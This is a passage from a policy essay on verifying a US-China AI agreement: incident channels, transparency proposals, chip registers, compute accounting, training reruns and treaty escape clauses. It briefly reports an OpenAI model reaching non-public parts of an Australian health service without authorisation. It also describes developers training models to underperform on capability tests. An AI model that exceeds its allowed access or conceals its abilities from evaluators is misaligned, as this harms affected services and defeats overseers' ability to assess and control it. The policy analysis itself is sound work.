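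Exchanges between technical staff are slower and vaguer, but they could explain how DeepSeek had done it, which Americans disagreed about in the week of the crash. A Chinese engineer who had spent a year discussing V2 with American counterparts could have pointed them to the published methods. Officials would still have to listen to their own scientists, and in 2024 the scientists who had read DeepSeek's papers had little influence on what politicians expected.

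### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed on an incident channel and on talks that might lead to some exchange of testing methods. They reached this agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. The ministry said it respected the American wording, "super intelligence", without quite adopting it.

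The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, compared the need for such a channel to the Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House. But he said that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom one would call (ABP Live, *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*).

Bessent, who had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue, gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgment. The incident channel would carry alerts about either country's own models. Bessent added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences,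 as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A government can share its best practices for testing without sharing its test results. It could hand over its entire testing manual and not mention the model it had finished that week.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little to this. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report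 cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That is hard to reconcile with his remarks on the same trip against controlling the technology.

Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert. They do not seem to have said since. China's summary of the September agreement also left out pre-release model testing, which Bessent expected the talks to cover.

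Experts interviewed by VOA differed on what the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have required a call to Beijing under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report what its companies do not tell it, so both would first need domestic reporting rules.

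Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. This would address a worry, raised by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and summarised by EconoTimes, that without common criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An official could then report an incident at a particular level, and the other side would know roughly what to expect next. It seems a sensible proposal that would take few resources, though the two governments would have to agree on how dangerous various accidents are.

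Even with perfect definitions, an incident channel would not reveal progress in capability. DeepSeek trained, tested and published R1 without an incident such as an agent escaping or a hospital losing its computers, so nobody would have had a reason to use the channel. The same is true of V2 and Kimi K2. A secret training run above an agreed ceiling would also go unreported as long as nothing went wrong.

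An alert might accidentally reveal a government's capabilities. A government that admits its agents have broken into a foreign network also admits that they can, which gives it a reason to report late or leave out details. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. If the channel lasted, an official alarmed by a rival's new model might at least have someone to call and ask about it.

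Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, a Chinese release that seemed to put China ahead could end the dialogue when it would be most useful.

### Plan A's total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would disclose far more. Under what it calls total research transparency, everyone could see anything that an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and measurements of how performance grows with scale. Anyone could also run the experiments that researchers can run. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. These details come from a review of the plan on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a researcher at METR, which evaluates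 AI models for danger.

This would prevent surprises that narrower measures miss. If a laboratory found a much more efficient algorithm, its rivals would see the first small experiments, perhaps months before anyone trained a large model with it. They would not have to know in advance what to ask. The reviewer had recently asked several American companies about the risk of losing control of their models, and had to show how every question related to that risk. The companies sent official answers and could remove whatever they liked from the published report. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. An agreement that relied on questionnaires would have the same problem, because a surprise usually comes from something nobody thought to ask about.

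Under total transparency, the companies would lose most of their valuable secrets, and the United States would give up a large part of its lead. The METR reviewer, though enthusiastic, expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement, with independent auditors inside the companies.

A common objection is that a covert project could read the published research too. In one branch of the scenario, China starts such a project when the pause takes full effect in 2030 and builds superintelligence in about 2044. Without the pause, the leading companies would have built it in 2031. A reader asked why one year of work should take the covert project more than ten, when it could see nearly every algorithmic discovery made during that time.

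One reply is that a covert project would have too little compute, the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world would have the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. Under Plan A, the parties also improve their AI mainly by adding compute instead of by finding better algorithms, partly so that there are fewer published discoveries for a covert project to copy.

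Rough arithmetic suggests that this answer is only as good as the accompanying plan for slowing algorithmic progress. The covert project has about 1/200 of the world's research compute. If research speed were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do a year of the world's research. If speed grows only with the square root of compute, it would need √200, or about 14 years, which happens to be close to the scenario's figure. But if published discoveries let the project get four times as much out of each chip, the same square-root rule means it works twice as fast and finishes in about seven years.

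One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan was much too open. He expected researchers to eventually publish an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and nobody could take it back. He proposed letting only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, making it a crime to pass it on, and stationing Chinese officials and scientists in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then have the algorithm, and either could run it secretly. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

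The critic's version would keep the two governments informed, but advances would still surprise legislators and other countries. Publication informs everyone but also helps them catch up, which shortens the response window in Gan's model. A reader of Plan A made the related point that if the deal collapsed after years of open research, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence instead of one or two.

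### When openness is dangerous to the state that offers it

States could save a lot of money by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. A state has to be open enough to prove that it is complying, but the same openness may show its rival how to attack it.

In simplified form, let *c* be the least openness that would convince the rival, and *s* the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

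*c* ≤ *s*

If *c* is greater than *s*, the state will refuse to be open enough, even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

A government can have something to hide from inspectors besides a violation, because what they learn can also help an enemy attack it. In Iraq, inspectors looking for forbidden weapons wanted to enter sites belonging to the security services that kept Saddam Hussein in power. Information from those sites could also help an enemy find him, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of the services' buildings.

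Satellites eased the problem for the United States and the Soviet Union. When they agreed in 1972 to limit their long-range missiles, each relied on its own satellites to count the other's silos. The satellites were already overhead, so signing revealed little more to either side.

In AI, transparency creates a risk of theft as much as of attack. A rival that learns how a laboratory trains its models can copy the method, and a rival that learns where the weights are can try to steal them. Training code and model designs are therefore the hardest things to disclose. Plan A avoids the theft of research secrets by sharing all of them, but it keeps the weights secure because they would still be worth stealing.

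The start and approximate size of a training run are much safer to disclose, because they show what a rival is attempting but not how. A thief might use them to estimate when new weights will be ready, so a notice should probably leave out the exact location and finishing date. Methods for testing safety are even safer to disclose, except where they show how to bypass a model's safeguards. That may be why the American plans for the dialogue with China include them.

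Test scores don't reveal methods, but they can show a rival that something is possible. DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model could work, though DeepSeek may well have been working on one already. Scores also show how close the competitors are, and in some of the theoretical models discussed earlier, this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Scores on hacking tests may also be secret for ordinary military reasons.

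None of these safer disclosures would give clear warning of a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which was the main surprise of January 2025. Parties might give that warning without exposing the algorithm if each chose a fixed set of tests and reported every year how much compute it now needs to train a model that passes them. If the figure fell from 8 × 10^23 FLOP to 4 × 10^23, the others would know that efficiency had doubled and could start discussing the ceiling before a new model made headlines. DeepSeek published something similar when it compared V2 with its predecessor, although it also explained the method. A party could easily hide its progress by reporting too high a figure, so the others would need a way to check it.

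## Verifying whether a rival has kept to the limits

Compute is the obvious thing for the parties to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organisation's scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, mainly because frontier AI requires it. The chips are also expensive, and few factories make them. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices to face severe political difficulties. A limit on training avoids most of these difficulties because frontier training takes place in large data centres.

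### Finding the chips

Inspectors need a list of chips before they can check anything else. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. The register would record where the chips are, their type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The parties would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until they were destroyed under supervision, so that a government couldn't report working chips as broken and run them elsewhere.

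Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins. At that rate they would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster is not much use to a cheat. A cheat might link many small clusters together, but this is hard on a large scale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more worried about groups of data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small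 sites.

The other parties also have to find chips that are missing from the register. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden data centre may be hard to spot. Under Plan A, which takes the same approach, the United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the factories. Investigators would trace existing chips through customer records, and the two governments would then move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, reports the plan's estimate that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

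Current estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of the country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China, including chips that its companies rent remotely, at between 1.8 and 4.8 million. That range spans 15 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide, whereas Plan A would leave only 1.5 percent untraced. Outsiders made both estimates without inspections or full sales records, so a treaty should narrow the range considerably, although smugglers also falsify records.

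### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out what the chips are being used for. Under the MIRI draft, a developer that wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first submit its code, training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take any data away. During the run, the agreement's technical staff could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities.

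The draft sets a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights and cannot be recalled, but a treaty could try to limit how much anyone improves them.

Approving declared runs does not rule out undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do this called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips did each hour. Inspectors verify enough of the record to show that a forbidden run could not have fit in the remaining hours. For example, they might rerun part of the recorded work on other machines and compare the results. The rerun would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code.

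Inspectors could also make chips unsuitable for large-scale training. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. For a model with V3's 671 billion weights, a full set of corrections at two bytes each takes up about 1.3 terabytes, whereas a long written answer takes up a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Such a group could still answer customers' questions but would be poorly suited to a large training run. Article VII of a related draft treaty would allow limits like this, as well as limits on how fast or how precisely chips calculate. A developer might get round a bandwidth limit with training methods that need less communication, which people are already working on for commercial reasons.

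MIRI has also published a more elaborate system in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Devices on the network cables would capture evidence of what the chips were doing. The operator would commit to its records in advance so it could not rewrite them later, and inspectors would repeat a random sample of the work on isolated machines. The aim is to establish which hardware performed each pass through a model, and when.

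According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), chips might eventually be able to report how much compute a job used, and perhaps what data and training methods, without revealing trade secrets. A chip's rough location could also be verified by timing its responses to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying the response can only make the chip seem farther away. However, anyone who extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its responses can respond from somewhere else. A state might also tamper with a chip before it leaves the factory, and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough protection against that.

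The table gives the rough state of each method.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips exist and have not moved | Available now, given access |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Hidden sites, forbidden research | Available now, with long precedent |
| Protected computing on Nvidia chips | A test ran on the right model | On the market, perhaps not secure against a state |
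| Memory wiping | Chips hold no hidden data | Early prototype |
| Bandwidth limits | Chips cannot easily join a large run | Proposal, needing minor changes to existing technology |
| Location reports from chips | Rough whereabouts of each chip | Proposal, needing more secure chips |
| Network devices and sampled recomputation | What each chip calculated and when | Proposal |
| Partial reruns | A training record is genuine | Proposal, needing a data centre both sides trust |
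| Secure processors attached to chips | Compliance, without revealing the work | Proposal |

Memory wiping counts as a prototype because MIRI's working paper links to a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they examined still needed years of research, but that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the monitoring technology in Plan A was still one to two years away. IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, wants the government to have a fully verifiable data centre built and intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without a rival's help.

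Monitoring should not be prohibitively expensive. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Low costs would help a great deal in Gan's model, where how long an agreement can last depends largely on the cost of monitoring. Inspectors can compensate for missing technology, but only if governments let them into some of the most secret buildings in either country.

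### Better algorithms under the same ceiling

An earlier example assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year under a fixed compute ceiling. If it grows by a factor *g* each year instead, then after *t* years a fixed ceiling *C* allows as much effective training as

*C* × *g*^*t*

would have allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues use a *g* of 3 in their 2025 draft, based on work by Ho and colleagues (2024). That study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means a yearly factor of between 1.8 and 5.3. Amodei, in his essay on DeepSeek in January 2025, guessed about 4.

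The table applies these rates to the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long it would be before a legal training run could match R1, which used about four times the ceiling.

| Yearly gain | Effective training after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until a legal run could match R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (low end) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 5.9 times | 28 months |
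| 3 (MIRI draft) | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 15 months |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 12 months |
| 5.3 (high end) | 5.3 times | 28 times | 147 times | 10 months |

After three years the highest figure in the table is about 25 times the lowest, so the parties would know that the ceiling had become looser but not by how much. The true figure could also lie outside the table's range. Developers made these gains while training ever larger models, and some of their methods may help only at large scale. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If that is close, progress under a low, fixed ceiling would be much slower. But AI systems now do part of the research, which could speed progress up.

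Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The parties would have time to notice steady gains weakening the ceiling, but they might not learn of a jump that size until somebody released the model.

The parties could lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to cut it from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years to keep effective training compute constant. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to little more than half of one. Inspectors would then need to track single chips, and eventually powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer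 machines, and think it would be wrong even if it were possible.

In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The country that had just found a better algorithm would have the least reason to approve. A schedule of cuts agreed in advance would remove the need for that approval, but it would have to assume a rate of algorithmic progress. If the parties assumed a threefold improvement each year and the true figure was 5.3-fold, legal training runs would be over five times as effective after three years as they were at the start, despite the cuts.

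Limits on research apply to algorithms. Scher and colleagues think these limits might be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. The approved list of techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar method in code submitted for a medium-sized run would be evidence of forbidden research. R1's training method might well have been discovered this way before the main run began. But experiments below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and researchers can keep a good idea to themselves until the agreement ends. The limits would also be seriously intrusive. The draft would have governments keep track of scientists, and its drafters acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse this.

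Another commenter on Plan A doubted that regulators could keep up with research. He imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a training dataset intended to make its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model seems cleverer, although the usual benchmarks don't show it. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, spends weeks talking to its Indian counterpart, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the method. He expected such a system to slow progress by no more than a factor of two. That would still be worth having, because at half the usual speed a threefold yearly gain becomes about 1.7-fold, and effective training grows about 5-fold in three years instead of 27-fold.

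Tests of internal models would measure capability directly, however a developer had achieved it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. A test can therefore catch a dangerous model only after training has begun. Regular tests of unreleased models could have let inspectors see the abilities of DeepSeek's R1 develop before the public did.

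A developer could evade the tests by submitting a weaker model or by training a strong one to do badly. Inspectors can detect a substituted model by checking that the one they test was produced by the monitored run. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a low score looks the same whether a model lacks an ability or conceals it. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is young, so inspectors might miss important properties even when they have the right model. The tests are also intrusive, since they require access to weights that every laboratory is trying to protect from theft.

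### An inquiry after a surprise release

This example, with invented numbers, shows what inspectors could do in the first few weeks. Suppose an agreement has the MIRI draft's ceiling, register and reporting rules but allows research on algorithms. A Chinese company releases an open-weight model that American experts would have expected to take 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the legal limit. The company had declared a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP at a site with 2,048 H100s. If the declaration is true, the company used about a sixth of the expected compute, an efficiency gain equal to some 20 months of normal progress. That would be surprising but not absurd, given how much the transformer improved training efficiency.

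The inspectors would already have the company's declaration, and they could check within a day whether the released model was the declared one. When a training run ends, they can record a fingerprint of the final weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the published file has the same fingerprint, the company has not secretly trained the model further. A mismatch would not prove cheating, because companies often adjust a model before release, but the company would have to account for the extra compute.

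Verifiers can then check whether the declaration is plausible by calculating how fast each chip must have run. Dividing Scher and colleagues' estimate for V3, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, by DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours gives about 3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is 30 percent of an H100's rated speed at the usual precision, which is reasonable for real training. In the invented case, chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need about 562,000 chip-hours, or eleven days on the whole cluster. A calculated speed above the rated speed would mean the declaration was false, while a very low one might mean the chips had spent part of the time on something else.

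The declaration also has to cover more than the main training run. As Allen told the House science committee, DeepSeek's cost figure left out fine-tuning and earlier experiments. The MIRI draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. An agreement that counted only the main run would let a company do much of its training afterwards and still report a low figure.

Within the first week or so, inspectors could visit the site, compare the chips with the register, and review camera footage and electricity records. They would then account for the chips' time. In 90 days, 2,048 chips provide 4.42 million chip-hours. The declared run is 2 × 10^23 FLOP below the ceiling, and hidden training of that amount would take about 140,000 chip-hours, or 3.2 percent of the total. The company would therefore have to explain nearly 97 percent of its chips' time to prove that the site could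 not have exceeded the limit.

Such accounting may be feasible at a small site, but at one with 100,000 chips the same hidden training would take less than 0.07 percent of the available hours. Ordinary faults and idle time would probably take up more than that. Large data centres would need something besides accounting, such as bandwidth limits or continuous monitoring.

Partial reruns could follow in the second or third week if the parties had prepared a trusted data centre. Suppose the company saved the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points. Inspectors choose 30 of the stretches between them at random and train the model again from the start of each. The work comes to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take 128 H100s about five and a half days. If a fraction *f* of the record is false and inspectors check *k* stretches, the chance that they find at least one false stretch is about

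1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a tenth of the training record were false, 30 random checks would find a false stretch 96 percent of the time. But a rival may need to falsify only one stretch, in which it replaces the model's weights with those of a better model trained elsewhere. Thirty random checks would have a 3 percent chance of landing on that stretch, so inspectors should also rerun any stretch in which the model suddenly improved. They would have to tolerate small differences between the rerun and the record, because repeating the same training on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same result.

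After about a month, the inspectors might be able to conclude that the company had released the model it declared, that the record of its training was probably genuine, and that this site had no room for a larger run. These findings would answer many accusations sooner than most governments could settle them through diplomacy. They would reduce suspicion but not remove it, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

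Even a perfect result would leave some doubts. The company might have built a much larger model at a secret site and distilled it into the small one. The small model's training run would then be genuine and legal, but much of its ability would have come from an illegal run. Inspectors could search the training data for AI-written text, but they might struggle to tell which AI had written it. They also could not be sure where the better algorithm came from, because the company could have developed it through small, unmonitored experiments. Somebody would still have to decide whether an unexplained gap in the records was a clerical error or a sign of a hidden programme.

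All this assumes that, before the surprise, the companies were keeping records and inspectors had a right to see them. In January 2025 neither was true. An American inquiry into R1 would have had to start with DeepSeek's own paper and guesses about how many chips the company owned.

### How long a secret project could last

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how large a hidden project could be. According to the main result of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, as quoted by a reader, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and did so competently. This is an 80 percent interval and assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. The reader gives the median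 as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One of the authors noted that this was before allowing for detection, and the post says the team's intuitions about covert projects differed.

American intelligence might have several suspicious reports about such a project without having "unambiguous evidence" of it. A surprise release would then seem to confirm what some officials already believed, even if it had nothing to do with the hidden chips.

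A project of this size could ignore a ceiling like MIRI's. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 1.5 million H100s would in principle perform 10^24 operations in about 28 minutes. In practice nobody could coordinate that many chips that efficiently, but even a hundredth of them would need only two days. The ceiling restrains developers whose chips are registered, so an agreement that relies on it depends heavily on finding unregistered chips.

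A hidden project that stayed small would not catch up quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that a country with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The rough square-root rule used earlier gave about 14 years for a project with 500,000 chips. It gives only about eight years for one with 1.5 million, so the longer delay depends on detection or chips wearing out to keep the project small. One commenter on Plan A thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a hidden project would have to replace nearly all of its chips at least once while inspectors watched the factories.

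In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10 percent, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. That conclusion does not follow from the estimate, because a gamble with a 10 percent chance of success is worth taking if the prize is more than nine times as large as the loss from failure, and a government might value superintelligence that highly. A reader also objected that China might gain from the agreement anyway because it would slow the Americans down. A secret project would then give China an extra chance to win on top of a deal it already liked. Whether the loss from failure can be made larger depends on what the other parties do once they discover the project.

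Estimates of the chance of detection are even less reliable, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate them. A commenter who wanted the world to dismantle its chip factories thought there was a better than 70 percent chance that spies would uncover a covert project. The timing of the discovery also matters, since a project found in its second year has probably achieved little, while one found in its ninth might be nearly finished.

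### When a party breaks the rules openly

Even with perfect verification, the parties would only learn that someone had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for finding secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones. A government could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the next day, using chips that had been on the register for years.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which special hardware only verifies what chips are doing from agreements in which the hardware also enforces the rules by blocking forbidden work. In their model, described earlier, verification alone can keep an agreement stable only if the first state to defect has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If the other states need months to confirm reports of a defection and reassemble their research teams, the defector's chance could easily be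 higher than that.

Hardware that blocks forbidden work would give the others more time, because the defector would first have to defeat the locks or obtain chips without them. Governments would also have to concede more. Each would fill its own data centres with chips it could not fully control, and would have to trust that its rival had no secret way round the locks.

Scher and colleagues would make a breakout harder by gathering chips in fewer places, where the other parties could watch them and disable them if necessary. They considered getting rid of the chips and the factories, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Plan A, by contrast, keeps adding compute. Tom Davidson, a critic cited in *Additional research for Plan A*, compares the extra compute to dry tinder because a government could quickly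 redirect it to forbidden research if the agreement broke down. With each year of successful verification, there would be more of this compute, and both sides would know where it was and how much there was.

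## Escape clauses and limited responses

A government may learn from an inquiry what its rival has done, but it still has to respond. If it can only carry on as before or leave the agreement, it may leave over a problem that a smaller step would have solved. Drafters can write smaller steps into the agreement, as trade negotiators have done for decades.

### Why an agreement might permit exceptions

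An escape clause lets a country suspend a commitment without violating or ending the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) tries to explain why almost all trade agreements have some version of one. A government that has promised low tariffs may later face a surge of imports and an industry that demands protection. Under world trade rules, it can raise the tariff temporarily if it compensates the exporting country or accepts equivalent retaliation. It then returns to its obligations with its reputation intact. Its partners tolerate the exception because they may want one themselves.

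In the model, governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause. They then set their trade barriers in each round, while political pressure at home rises and falls unpredictably. A government under severe pressure abandons the agreement if the penalty is too high, but if it is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves hardly anything.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose staying in an agreement is worth 10 to a government. Breaking the rules would bring a political gain of 1 in 80 percent of years, 4 in 15 percent, and 12 in the remaining 5 percent.

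| Cost of using the clause | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Uses the clause every year |
| 2 | Uses it one year in five |
| 6 | Uses it one year in twenty |
| 15 | Never uses it, and leaves the agreement in the worst years |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is between 4 and 10, the government uses it only in real emergencies and stays in the agreement. Without a usable clause, the government has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year. If two such governments sign a five-year agreement and their bad years are independent, the chance that at least one leaves is 40 percent.

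Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with forever, and the prospect of exceptions lowers the stakes. Rosendorff and Milner expect escape clauses to be most common where leaders are least sure they can keep complying, as seems to be the case with AI.

The argument applies only partly to AI. A government can lower a tariff again, but its researchers cannot forget what they learned during six months of forbidden training. The political pressure in the model also arises at home, whereas after a surprise it comes from the rival's actions, so a rival could provoke or exaggerate it. Arms control negotiators have been warier of exceptions than trade negotiators have. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, had no escape clause.

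The other common form of flexibility is a right to leave. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined how treaties regulate this right, including how much notice a departing state must give. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on their work to explain that a right to leave might attract members because it insures them against being stuck if others leave or conditions change. A long notice period also protects members from a partner leaving suddenly to gain an advantage.

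### Adjusting, suspending and withdrawing

When parties adjust a limit, they change the rule for the future and stay bound by the new one. They might lower a compute ceiling if algorithms improve. When a party suspends an obligation, it stops observing one rule for a time but still follows the rest. When it withdraws, all its obligations end, including any duty to admit inspectors.

A state that withdraws from an AI agreement can shut inspectors out, but one that only suspends a compute ceiling can still let them watch what it trains, so its rivals can see how far it has gone. A suspension clause should therefore require inspections to continue. Russia took roughly the opposite approach in February 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It refused inspections and stopped exchanging data but said it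 would keep to the numerical limits. That would be a poor model for AI, because a government can switch a data centre to forbidden training much faster than it can build missiles.

General treaty law gives states some ways out of a treaty that has no escape clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. But the convention covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. Negotiators would surely discuss outsiders, which might rule out this justification, so an explicit clause would be safer.

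### The naval escalator clause

The best-known self-adjusting limit came out of the naval talks of the 1930s. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which had restricted the great powers' warships since 1922. Japan walked out of the talks on a successor in January 1936, and Italy also declined to sign. The United States, Britain and France signed the new treaty without them.

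The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. If any of the Washington powers had not accepted the gun limit by 1 April 1937, it would rise to 16 inches. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. Nobody had to prove that Japan was building anything. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the democracies lacked the solid evidence they needed to accuse another power, and the escalator clause let them hedge.

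The higher limit helped the United States more than Britain. The Americans had designed their next battleships for 14-inch guns but could still switch to 16-inch ones, while the British had already ordered 14-inch guns for the King George V class and had to keep them. An escape clause is of little use to a party that has committed to production before the clause takes effect.

The second change was harder to trigger. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. The treaty let a party exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did, after notifying the other parties and consulting them for three months. The three governments gave notice on 31 March and on 30 June signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The new limit was still too low to match the Yamato, which Japan had begun building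 in November 1937. That battleship had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons, though the Western governments did not know its size.

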